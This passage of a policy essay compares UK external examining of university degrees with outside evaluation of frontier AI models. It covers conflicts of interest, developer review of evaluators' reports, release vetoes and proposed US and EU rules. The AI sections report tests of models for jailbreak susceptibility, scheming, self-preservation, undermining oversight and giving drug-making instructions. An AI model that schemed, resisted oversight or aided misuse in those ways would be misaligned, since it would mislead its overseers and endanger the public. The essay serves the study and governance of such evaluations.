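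A developer should not be able to use security concerns to veto an evaluator. The fund could have every evaluator vetted before it assigns any of them, so that a developer must object to a person's clearance before knowing whether she will be its evaluator. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site, keeping them physically away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures work equally well whoever chooses the evaluator.

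If a common fund became the only customer for evaluations, evaluators would have to please its managers, and any mistake they made about which dangers matter could affect every assessment. AI evaluation already depends on a few funders. It would therefore be sensible to let donors and governments keep paying for separate work, including tests the fund had turned down.

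## Familiarity and reciprocity among peers

Even if an independent fund appointed and paid every external examiner in the country, some would still be friends of the professors whose marking they reviewed. An examiner's judgement is independent if she would reach the same conclusion about the same scripts whoever had marked them, and she can lack this independence even if she is unpaid.

An external examiner might lack independence because she likes the people whose marking she is checking and doesn't want to tell them it is too generous. She might depend on them, because one of them will soon be examining her own department. Or she might never have met them, but have learned to mark in a department so similar that their mistakes look normal to her. Familiarity, mutual dependence and a shared outlook often occur together, but they need different remedies, because banning friends from examining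 each other, for example, wouldn't correct a shared outlook.

### How cosy is it?

*Outside looking in* (Attwood, 2009) collected opinions from both sides after a year of bad publicity about standards. Richard Royle, who taught law at the University of Central Lancashire, said that examiners were "often friends of the module leaders". Charles Penn, a microbiologist at Birmingham, thought that universities barely checked whom their departments had chosen, but that most examiners were honest and searching. The Quality Strategy Network, a body for university quality staff, knew of no evidence that universities chose examiners who were too close to the course team.

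The review that led to the Finch Report considered the criticism that "familiarity breeds cosiness". Its discussion paper, Universities UK, GuildHE and the QAA's *Review of External Examining Arrangements in the UK* (2010), acknowledged that a system staffed mostly by academics could look too cosy from outside. But the review group found no substantial evidence of widespread failure, and rejected a national register of examiners as expensive and bureaucratic. It proposed common criteria for appointing examiners instead, and said the sector should reconsider a register if these didn't work. Two of the review's three sponsors represent universities and colleges, so the review was itself a form of peer judgement.

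In a 2015 Higher Education Academy survey, 34% of examiners agreed that there was a risk of too cosy a relationship with the staff they examined. The report gives two figures for quality officers, 38% in one paragraph and 30% in the next, so it isn't clear which group was more worried. In their written comments, only a few examiners thought the danger was real, and several felt insulted by the suggestion.

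An examiner who reads a friend's marking a little more sympathetically than a stranger's will probably not notice the difference. Examiners already have to declare conflicts of interest. If they also declared ordinary acquaintance, a university could compare reports from examiners who knew the department's staff with reports from those who didn't.

### Returning the favour

Mike Cuthbert, a law lecturer at Northampton, told Attwood that people examine because "they hope others will do their bit in return for their university". This reciprocity is mostly healthy, but it becomes a problem when two departments examine each other.

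Suppose two chemistry departments swap examiners. Each examiner knows that if she writes a harsh report, her own department could receive one within months. Both have a reason to be lenient, even if they never discuss it. QAA therefore treats a swap between related courses as a conflict of interest, and advises universities to avoid it and to have a procedure for cases where they can't.

Universities can obey this rule and still examine one another in a ring. A lecturer from university A examines at B, someone from B examines at C, and someone from C examines at A. The pressure is much weaker than in a swap, because a harsh report on B gives C no reason to punish A. But in a subject with only a few departments, reputations spread, and a lecturer known to be difficult might make it harder for her own department to find an examiner. QAA also recommends that each university keep a central register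 of its appointments. A university could use its register to help spot a swap, but it would need one shared between universities to spot a ring.

### Examiners from similar universities

The Higher Education Academy also asked its 602 examiners where they worked and where they examined. It analysed the 520 appointments for which the examiner named both institutions. It grouped universities mainly by how much of their income came from research. The table merges those groups into three.

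| Appointing university | Examiner from a research-intensive university | From one in between | From a mainly teaching university | Appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-intensive (Russell Group and others with at least 22% of income from research) | 64% | 12% | 23% | 184 |
| In between (8% to 21%) | 32% | 14% | 46% | 50 |
| Mainly teaching (below 8%) | 20% | 17% | 61% | 269 |
| All appointments | 36% | 15% | 47% | 520 |

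The rows don't add up to 100% because a few examiners came from specialist arts colleges or private providers. The last row also includes 17 appointments made by such institutions.

If universities had picked at random from these examiners, every row would look roughly like the last one. Research-intensive universities took 64% of their examiners from their own group, compared with 36% if they had chosen at random. Mainly teaching universities favoured their own group less strongly. They took 61% of their examiners from it, but a random choice would have given 47%, because nearly half the examiners in the sample worked at such universities.

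These preferences add up over time. If a department at a research-intensive university has one examiner at a time, each serving for four years, the rates in the table give it about a 45% chance of going 12 years without an examiner from a mainly teaching university. With random choice, the chance would be about 15%.

Some of this clustering is unavoidable because some subjects are taught mainly in one type of university, but some is probably snobbery. An anonymous academic told Attwood that Russell Group academics would probably not choose examiners from a less research-intensive university, and that examiners also consider the status of the university that invites them.

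It is less clear how much the clustering harms marking. Markers from different types of university were about equally strict at Advance HE's calibration events, so more mixing between types might do little to correct marks. It could do more to challenge what similar departments take for granted, such as how much of a degree should depend on coursework. An examiner whose own department sets the same mixture of essays and exams is unlikely to question it.

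### Term limits and the fresh view

Familiarity also grows during the job, which is one reason for limiting an examiner's term, usually to four years. QAA advises former staff and students to wait five years before examining at their old university, and until any students they taught or studied with have finished. It also suggests that nobody hold more than two posts at once, which gives newcomers a chance but limits how many universities an examiner can compare.

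The Office for Students doesn't want former external examiners as judges in its calibration exercises, and it gives the same reason that QAA gives for limiting examiners' terms. After four years of reading a department's scripts, an examiner may have absorbed the department's idea of what deserves a mark of 65.

Another reason, which the OfS doesn't mention, seems at least as strong. A former examiner has approved the university's past results, so if the exercise found that its firsts were too generous, she would have to admit that she had missed this. Both reasons apply almost equally to a current examiner in her fourth year, whom the OfS would allow to take part. The other judges on the panel provide some protection, and a shared outlook is less likely because they come from several types of institution.

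The drawback of term limits is that they remove the examiners with the longest memory of a department's standards. A new examiner brings a fresh perspective but can't tell whether work marked 65 this year would have earned 62 when her predecessor started.

### Why use peers at all

An examiner from outside the subject would have no friends in the department but could not judge the work. Only another specialist can do that, and specialists tend to know one another. In the Higher Education Academy's survey, 89% of examiners and 94% of quality officers thought peer evaluation was appropriate.

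Peers also learn from examining and, unlike a professional inspector, they have courses of their own to improve. More than half the examiners in the survey said they did it mainly to see how other courses worked and to bring good ideas back to their own.

The system is also cheap. Jon Renyard, who chaired the Quality Strategy Network's executive committee, told Attwood that there must be some 25,000 external examiner posts. At Edge Hill's current fee, these would cost about £13 million a year. An inspectorate with full-time specialists in every subject would almost certainly cost far more.

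A small subject puts this case to the test. Suppose eight universities teach a rare language, and each has three academics qualified to examine it, 24 in all. One of the departments needs an examiner:

1. It can't use its own three people, which leaves 21.
2. It can't use the three colleagues of its last examiner, counting her among them, which leaves 18.
3. Its own staff examine at two other universities, so the rule against swaps excludes six more, which leaves 12.
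4. Half of those have recently worked or published with its staff, which leaves six.
5. Two already hold two posts, which leaves four.

The rules have excluded five-sixths of the experts, and the remaining four probably still know the department's staff from conferences. If two of them decline, the department has only two to choose from.

QAA recognises the problem and suggests extra contractual requirements or oversight by a chief external examiner. Universities could also appoint examiners from abroad. In 2015, 55% of quality officers supported this, according to the Higher Education Academy, but most of those who commented saw practical obstacles, such as different grading systems. Foreign examiners would also be of little help with degrees taught in Welsh.

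A department would often do better to pair a specialist who knows the department with someone from a neighbouring subject who doesn't. A linguist may be unable to check a translation from Old Norse, but she can ask the specialist why one translation deserved 72 and another 61, and notice if the answer is vague. If the department has to relax a rule, it should accept an examiner who knows its staff before it agrees to swap examiners with another department, because a second examiner can offset one person's friendship more easily than a bargain that benefits both departments.

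### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The closest counterpart in AI is a developer that tests a competitor's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results simultaneously in August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their own models that would have interfered with the tests.

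| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying an operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Best of all the models on direct conflicts, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up answers | Refused up to 70% of questions, but were often wrong when they did answer |
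| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning than without it |

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic looked for problems such as sycophancy, self-preservation and a willingness to help with misuse, and for abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. It found no serious misalignment in any of the models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

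The two companies show little sign of having gone easy on each other, since both published unflattering results about the other's models. They did not simply favour their own models either. OpenAI noted that, after allowing for mistakes by the automatic grader, the Claude models had done as well as o3 in one jailbreak test. But outsiders can't see what either company left out. Competitors also have different incentives from academics. Each company gains if the other's model looks worse, which discourages leniency, but both lose if the public decides that all such models are unsafe.

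A more obvious limitation is the tester's own outlook. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI took conversations that people had developed by attacking particular models and replayed the prompts to the others. Someone attacking Claude in earnest would adapt to its replies. OpenAI had also designed the set to probe its own models, and it acknowledges that other models may have weaknesses the set doesn't cover. An examiner who looks only for the mistakes her own students make may likewise miss others.

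The companies may also value different things. Suppose a cautious model declines 70 of 100 hard questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bolder one declines 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equal. A company that worries more about errors will prefer the cautious model, and one that cares more about usefulness will prefer the bolder one. OpenAI said Claude's high refusal rate limited its usefulness, which is one reasonable view.

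OpenAI was also reassured that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities. This may mean that both companies were right about what mattered, or that two companies with similar methods look in similar places. Anthropic did test some scenarios that OpenAI considered more specialised, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and such differences are a good reason to use a peer as evaluator.

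The exchange came too late to affect the release of any model it covered, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier the same month. If developers made such tests a regular condition of release, each would have more to fear from the other's next report. They could adopt the universities' rule against swaps. Four developers, for example, could test one another's models in a ring, so that no two tested each other. They could also agree on the tests and the publication date before anyone saw a result.

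### Shares and former colleagues

Independent evaluators can have close ties to developers too, because people with the right skills have often worked for a developer or may want to. Some still own shares in a former employer. Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million of shares in the company she is assessing. If her report lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000, far more than any external examiner has at stake. If she holds shares in a rival instead, she might profit from a harsh report.

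Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company she audits, and require her to disclose indirect conflicts. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them, because many of the experts hold such shares and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. In practice, though, former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, and anyone with an index fund may indirectly own a little of several developers.

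They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. QAA's five-year wait applies only to people who have left the university. Its list of conflicts doesn't cover an examiner who hopes the department will offer her a job when her term ends. Five years would be too long for AI, since anyone who left a developer in 2021 did so before ChatGPT existed. But even a short wait could exclude much of a small field.

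Brundage and colleagues suggest that, where a long wait is impractical, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor without that tie. As with pairing the Old Norse specialist with the linguist, the person with the specialist knowledge may end up making the real decision. Brundage and colleagues recognise that the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor, and suggest requiring her to sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Public registers of auditors' affiliations and shareholdings would let outsiders check for conflicts of interest.

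Disclosure is only a partial remedy. A reader who learns that an evaluator left the company eight months ago knows to be careful, but not how much to adjust the findings. For the most serious risks, it would be safer to have someone without such a tie repeat the most important tests.

### When competitors cooperate

Developers that examine one another face a legal risk that university departments rarely do, because the developers compete to sell the products they would be testing. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so whether developers can cooperate legally depends partly on how they do it.

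Two companies can test each other's public models and publish the results without restricting anything. If each agreed not to release a model without the other's approval, either could keep the other's product off the market, which would be much harder to defend. Yet that arrangement would most resemble external examining at Leeds, where every award needs the examiner's approval.

A competitor that tested a model before release would also learn what the company was about to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean team", an arrangement from company mergers that could help. Its members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. A developer could lend such a team to test a rival's unreleased model, provided its members then stayed away from their own company's product plans for a while.

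An independent evaluator could instead test both companies' models, so that the competitors never had to talk to each other. Some risk would remain, because information can leak between clients through a shared auditor. Regulators could help by saying in advance which exchanges they would accept.

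## What happens when an examiner objects

Even an external examiner who is independent of the department can achieve very little if the department is free to ignore her. Her influence depends on what the university has to do when she objects.

### Four kinds of power

Suppose an examiner thinks the marks for a history module are 5 points too high. If she can only advise, the department can keep the marks without giving a reason. If the university has a duty to respond, it must tell her why it is keeping them. If her objection and the reply are published, other people can compare them. With a veto, she could block the marks until somebody had dealt with the problem.

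UK examiners can always advise, and universities are expected to respond. Publication is limited, and examiners rarely have a veto. Leeds comes closest to giving them one, because its examiners must approve every award. At Exeter, the chair of the board has the final say.

An objection from an examiner without a veto may be dismissed quickly. *External examiners under pressure to uphold marks and avoid criticism* (Gill, 2008) quotes an examiner who found that several scripts had received first-class marks for an answer that was "almost totally wrong". In three short meetings, staff made it clear that an external had no authority to change the marks. The account is anonymous and reached the press through Geoffrey Alderman, a prominent critic of the system, so the department's side is missing.

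Fairness to students outside the sample is a good reason not to let examiners change individual marks, but it doesn't justify leaving a first-class mark on a wrong answer. The board could have had that question re-marked for everyone who answered it.

### Where an objection can stop

The route for a serious objection dates mainly from 2011, when Janet Finch led the inquiry published as Universities UK's *Review of external examining arrangements in universities and colleges in the UK*. It has three stages:

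1. The examiner raises the problem at the board and in her annual report, and the university replies.
2. If the reply doesn't satisfy her and the matter is serious, she writes in confidence to the vice-chancellor.
3. If that fails too, she takes the concern to a body outside the university.

Most objections probably end at the first stage, often because the university has dealt with them. In the Higher Education Academy's 2015 survey, 67% of examiners said the university had responded effectively to their annual report, and 24% didn't know or thought the question didn't apply. The remaining 9% or so were dissatisfied, roughly one in eight of those who gave a view. Some examiners told interviewers that departments could override their comments too easily.

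An objection may not reach the second stage because the examiner doesn't know the stage exists. Of the quality officers, 94% said their university told new examiners they could write to its head. Only 54% of examiners remembered being told, and 23% weren't sure. Both groups could be right if the information is somewhere in a long handbook. A university could fix this by printing the vice-chancellor's address on the report form.

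The third stage has changed since 2011. Finch's group had QAA in mind as the outside body, but QAA gave up its official role in England in 2023, so an examiner there would now go to the Office for Students (OfS). The OfS can investigate whether a university's degrees are credible and penalise it if they are not. But it doesn't require universities to have external examiners, so ignoring one does not in itself break a rule.

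None of these stages guarantees that anyone outside the department will reread the scripts. The vice-chancellor or the regulator could ask for a rereading, but could instead check only that the university had followed its procedure for replying.

### The Kingston music degree

In 2004 an external examiner for a music degree at Kingston University reported that students producing "sometimes unacceptable work" were passing at honours level, and that the department had overmarked some of it. She answered no to the question on the report form about whether standards were comparable with those of similar programmes at other UK institutions.

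In June 2008 the BBC published internal emails about her report, in a story that a blog reposted under its own headline, *Bullies from Kingston University tried to bully an External Examiner* (2008). One email to staff suggested asking her to make the answer "less damning" and added, "We must avoid externals with these attitudes in future". *Kingston showed ‘lack of regard’ for external examiner’s role, says QAA* (Newman, 2009) reports that the sender was the director of the MA course, who called the report unfair and worried that it would harm recruitment. The acting head of school then contacted the examiner, and she changed her answer to yes, but her comments about generous marking stayed in the main report.

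The examiner told the BBC that she had been warned of "dire consequences for the music school" if she didn't change the report. The university denied that anyone had put pressure on her. According to later emails, the school wanted a successor who was "sympathetic to and familiar with the challenges we face". Kingston said it was entirely appropriate to look for examiners who understood its teaching and its efforts to recruit a wider range of students.

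The university's position has some basis, because the form asked about "similar" programmes without defining the word. Kingston's standards might have been normal among universities that recruited the same kinds of students, which was the comparison on which the examiner agreed to say yes, but low compared with older universities whose students had much better school results. Either answer could have been honest. But the email gave publicity as the reason to change her answer, and did not suggest that she had chosen the wrong comparison.

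In July 2008 England's funding council passed a whistleblower's complaint to QAA. QAA interviewed senior managers and spoke to the examiner by telephone. Its *Causes for Concern* (2009) confirmed that someone had asked her to change a judgement and that she had submitted a revised report. According to Newman, QAA also accepted that she had been pressured, and thought the case implied a "lack of regard" for the examiner's role.

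Kingston had commissioned its own review from the registrar of Goldsmiths, another London university, who found Kingston's procedures "clear and robust". QAA gave this review only limited weight because the reviewers had not contacted any of the examiners who had raised concerns. A second examiner on the course had also complained of generous marking. The board of studies had considered those complaints and decided it was wrong to criticise the degree on that basis.

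QAA asked Kingston to review the music school's assessment, discuss the alleged overmarking at a suitable level and look again at its rules on examiners' independence. Kingston replied that it had restructured the school, given senior managers more oversight of examining and set up early alerts for concerns in examiners' reports. QAA was satisfied, left the university in good standing and planned to check progress in 2010.

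More than four years had passed since the examiner's report. A student who started a three-year degree in the autumn of 2004 would have graduated a year before the complaint reached QAA. QAA did not re-mark any work, so it established that the examiner had changed her answer but not which answer was right.

One case can't show how often this happens. QAA pointed out that Kingston received several hundred examiners' reports a year and found no sign of a wider problem. Gill's article gives four examples, but two of them closely match the Kingston emails and are probably the same dispute.

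### Does publication help?

QAA thought that a publication rule had strongly influenced events at Kingston. In 2004 universities had to publish summaries of external examiners' reports on a national website, where applicants could read an examiner's objections. The rule had gone by 2009, and QAA considered a repeat of those events highly unlikely.

That is probably too optimistic. A department can dislike a bad report even if only the vice-chancellor will read it, and it can look for a more sympathetic examiner next time without any publicity. Attwood reported in 2009 that the summaries had disappeared partly because people thought them too bland. Kingston shows one way a summary can become bland.

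A university could also reduce the pressure without secrecy by having the examiner send her report to its central quality office before the department sees it. If the department then persuaded her that she had made a mistake, she could correct it, and the office would keep both versions with her reason for the change. A department would be much less likely to ask for a softer answer if the request and the original answer both stayed on file.

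In August 2009 a House of Commons select committee complained, among other things, that examiners' reports were often not critical enough and that universities did not always act on them (Times Higher Education, *Standards*, 2009). The committee wanted universities to publish the reports in full, except for anything that would identify a student's marks. It also wanted examiners to have wide discretion to amend marks.

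The MPs also worried about what happens to people who raise concerns. Walter Cairns, a law lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had lost his seat on its academic board after alleging grade inflation in evidence to the inquiry, though he later got it back. The committee recommended stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. The government did not promise any and pointed to QAA's existing complaints procedure. It did agree that examiners with unresolved concerns needed somewhere independent to take them.

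Finch's inquiry delivered part of this. It recommended, in a Universities UK publication, that any student should be able to read the full reports on their course, apart from confidential letters to the vice-chancellor. The group recognised that this might make examiners' reports blander, and said it would rely on examiners' professionalism and on checks by QAA. It did not propose wider powers to change marks. It could not make universities adopt its proposals, but QAA wrote them into the Quality Code, in *Chapter B7 External examining*. Peter Williams, QAA's former head, called the recommendations "good, if modest", according to Times Higher Education's *'Let students see external reports'*.

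The National Union of Students surveyed 869 students for the 2015 review, and only 9% had seen an examiner's report, although 86% of quality officers said their university made the reports available in full. One institution told the review that it was hard to involve students in replies to examiners because staff usually write them in August and September, when students are away.

Low readership would matter less if the few readers included people who could act on a problem, such as a student representative or a journalist. But Finch's proposal covered current students, who have already chosen their course. A warning that the marking is too generous is more useful to an applicant, and perhaps to an employer. Kingston University later told its examiners that reports were public documents within the university, and that it might have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Outsiders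 can therefore sometimes get a report, but they have to know it exists and ask for it.

### The future of external examining in England

In its October 2025 white paper on post-16 education, the government said it would work with the OfS to assess the merits of continuing to use external examining in England. Times Higher Education's *External examining is failing to uphold UK standards. Discuss* (2025) notes that the government also plans to assess how far rising grades reflect an erosion of standards. Shortly before the white paper, the OfS had reminded universities that using external examiners is "not a regulatory requirement".

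The Office for Students (OfS), the regulator, has since set out its position in a paper for its board, *Report from the Quality Assessment Committee* (2026). It thinks that universities now provide better assurance about standards, partly by publishing statements that explain their degree results, but that the substantive concerns of the 2015 review remain. The committee's members also gave their views on how well external examining works, but the OfS withheld those views from publication.

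Stott, QAA's chief executive, was responding to a minister, Jacqui Smith, who had called the system "inward-focused". Stott argues that if only England dropped it, Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland would lose access to much of the pool of experienced examiners. Some professional bodies also use examiners' reports when they accredit courses. She would rather have QAA review how well universities have applied the 2022 principles.

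These are good reasons not to abolish the system quickly, but they don't fully answer the minister. Stott says that reports go up through a university's academic governance, but a critic would call that inward-focused. Clare Peddie of the University of St Andrews makes a stronger case in the Times Higher Education debate. Her university analyses and responds to about 150 reports a year from 130 examiners, at low cost, and examiners do the work early enough to help current students.

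Both sides would benefit from knowing what happens to examiners' objections. Each university could count how often its examiners said marks were too high or too low, how often it changed the marks, and how often it refused. At a university with 150 reports a year, this would take a few days. If universities rarely receive such objections, or usually reject them, external examining does little for standards, whatever it does for teaching. If they often change marks in response, the government would be giving up a more effective check on standards than it may realise.

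By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have announced a decision.

### When an AI evaluator objects

An outside evaluator of an AI model usually has less formal power than an external examiner. She can tell the developer what she found, but in most places the developer doesn't have to reply, and her contract may determine whether she can tell anyone else.

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model's safeguards fail against a simple attack, but the developer doesn't think this matters. She can raise it with the company's safety team and then its senior managers, if she knows who they are. If they release the model anyway, she can publish her findings, provided her contract allows it. Unlike an external examiner, she has no equivalent of a vice-chancellor to write to under the rules, and often no regulator with a duty to consider her complaint.

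Developers have good reasons to read a draft before publication, since it might reveal a trade secret, explain how to get round a safeguard still in use, or contain a mistake. But checking a draft for secrets is different from approving it. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed any finding, but a reader can't tell what METR would have published without that requirement.

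SecureBio's rule, which lets the developer remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings, is better. But it would not have prevented what happened at Kingston, where staff persuaded the examiner to change her finding herself. To guard against that too, an evaluator could give a copy of the first draft to someone outside both organisations before the developer sees it. If the developer then shows that a faulty tool caused a reported failure, the evaluator should correct the report and disclose the correction.

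The developer's review of the draft also needs a deadline. If an evaluator finishes 12 days into a month of testing and the developer takes 30 days to read her draft, the report comes out on day 42. If the model goes on sale on day 30, customers will already have used it for 12 days. With a 14-day limit, she could publish by day 26, four days before the sale begins.

### Should a finding stop a release?

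Brundage and colleagues report that findings from the government institutes have led developers to fix problems before release. The developers chose to make those fixes, however, and an evaluator's objection normally delays a release only if the company decides it should.

A veto would change that, but evaluators make mistakes too. Suppose developers plan to release 20 models, four of which have a serious flaw. An evaluator objects to three of the four, and also to two of the 16 sound ones. With a veto, she would block five models, two of them needlessly, and one flawed model would still be released. If she could only publish her objections, all 20 might be released.

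A duty to respond would fall between these. Before release, the developer would have to answer a serious objection in writing, signed by a named executive, and send both the objection and the answer to its board. That might delay five models by a week or two. The developer could use the time to show that two of the objections were mistaken. It could still override the other three, but a named executive would have done so knowingly and put the reasons on record.

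A veto would also make the choice of evaluator matter much more, because a developer that could choose its own evaluator would have a strong reason to pick one who would never use the veto. It would therefore be safer to leave the power to stop a release with a public authority, and to make sure that the evaluator's objection reaches that authority in time.

A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would then be the evaluator, so a private contractor would not have to pass an objection on to someone with authority.

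### What the law requires in December 2026

No US federal statute yet requires an outside evaluation of a frontier model. The rules that exist elsewhere give outside evaluators very different roles.

| Measure | Status | Role of outside evaluators | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | Evaluation expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The European Commission |
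| California | In force since January 2026 | Developer must disclose how far it used them | Nobody, under this law |
| New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | Nobody, under this law |
| Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audit | The audit itself carries no veto |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Annual audit, plus assessment by licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

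The EU code goes further than any other measure already operating. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. They must also give the Commission's AI Office any reports they have from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

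This creates something like the third stage of an examiner's objection, because an official with the power to act on the finding may read it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The public sees less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

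California's law relies on disclosure. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also protects employees who assess these risks and report a danger. An outside evaluator who reported the same danger could have less protection because she isn't an employee. The MPs who took up Walter Cairns's case might have recognised this gap.

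### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to hire a third party each year to audit whether they were following it. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

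A licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines very large developers as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if, for example, a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

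Under this bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. The verifier would therefore have a reason to refuse to soften a finding, because the original finding might later protect its licence, whereas the examiner at Kingston had little to gain by refusing.

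The rule could also lead verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to find. An examiner could similarly bury a warning about marking under 30 comments on the formatting of exam papers. And some good evaluators might not apply for a licence they could lose over a flaw nobody could have foreseen.

The bill's definition of "acceptable" is also a difficulty. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each would be. An evaluator may be able to estimate whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but she has no special expertise in predicting how much good it will do for medicine or the economy. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and reach opposite verdicts because one expected greater benefits.

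Under the bill, Commerce would write rules on how verifiers submit reports and protect trade secrets. Developers would have to justify any redactions. State attorneys general could receive reports on request, which is useful because an objection that one official ignored could still reach another. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

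The sponsors want a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, so the bill could displace state laws like California's. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

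### Inspecting the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would make somebody responsible for the verifiers' quality, and Kalkar and colleagues also want a separate body to license evaluators and review their work. The best-known precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Until then, American auditors had largely supervised one another.

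The PCAOB registers the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. It inspects the biggest firms every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the files of selected audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for her conclusions. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Fees from those companies and from brokers pay for the board, so the audit firms don't fund their own inspector.

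An inspector of AI evaluations might pick one and ask for the test transcripts, the first draft of the report and the developer's comments. The inspector could then see whether the evaluator had found a problem and dropped it, and whether there was a good reason. Repeating the tests would show whether the evaluator's numbers were right, but not whether someone had persuaded the evaluator not to report them.

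Kingston shows why the inspector should read individual files. QAA audited the whole university in 2005, a year after the music examiner changed her answer, and found that its external examining was working effectively. That may have been true in general, but an audit of procedures was unlikely to uncover one altered report among several hundred. An inspector who compared the first and final versions of reports would have had a much better chance, provided the university had kept both.

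The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in particular audits without naming the companies audited, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes them within a year. An AI inspector could do the same, which would give evaluators a reason to fix weak procedures quickly and still let readers learn about tests that did not support the conclusions drawn from them.

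Because the field has only a handful of leading evaluators, a small team could inspect their work. The survey of 75 system cards described earlier found about 166 evaluations by outside organisations, so reading the files for one in ten would mean about 17 inspections. A new agency may seem excessive for such a small field, and it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. A government AI institute could house the team at first, as long as the team didn't inspect the institute's own evaluations.

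## How far the comparison between universities and AI developers holds

Using evidence about external examiners to predict how AI evaluators will perform is an argument by analogy. It has three premises:

1. In both fields, experts judge complicated performance without an agreed measure that could settle their disagreements.
2. In both, the people who do the checking have ties to the organisations they check.
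3. In universities, these two features make the checking less reliable.

If all three premises are true, AI evaluation probably has the same weaknesses as external examining. The third matters most, because a shared feature supports this prediction only if it causes the weakness. External examiners, for example, read quickly partly because universities pay them for about 30 hours a year. AI evaluators work on different terms, so the examiners' speed doesn't show how carefully AI evaluators work.

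### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true of developers' decisions but only partly true of their test scores. A program can check whether a model broke into a simulated computer, so that score needs no human judgement. But somebody still has to decide what the scores mean. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. No test has a score at which a model starts to replace such an expert, just as no single feature makes an essay a first.

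Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low". Two careful people could easily give different ratings based on the same evidence. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that when outsiders review a developer's whole argument for safety, their conclusions vary with their expertise and the framework they use.

The second premise is true of both fields, though the ties differ. An examiner may know the department's staff or need a favour from them, while an evaluator depends on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

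The evidence for the third premise is uneven. Many studies have found that university markers disagree, and Bloxham and Price note that markers seem to keep their personal standards even when they have chances to negotiate shared ones. There is much less evidence that examiners' ties make them lenient. It consists mainly of reports of pressure from a minority of examiners and a few cases like Kingston. Gujarat's pollution audits provide better evidence on that point, although the auditors there took measurements rather than gave opinions. Universities are therefore a better guide to how AI evaluators will disagree than to how often they will be lenient with a developer.

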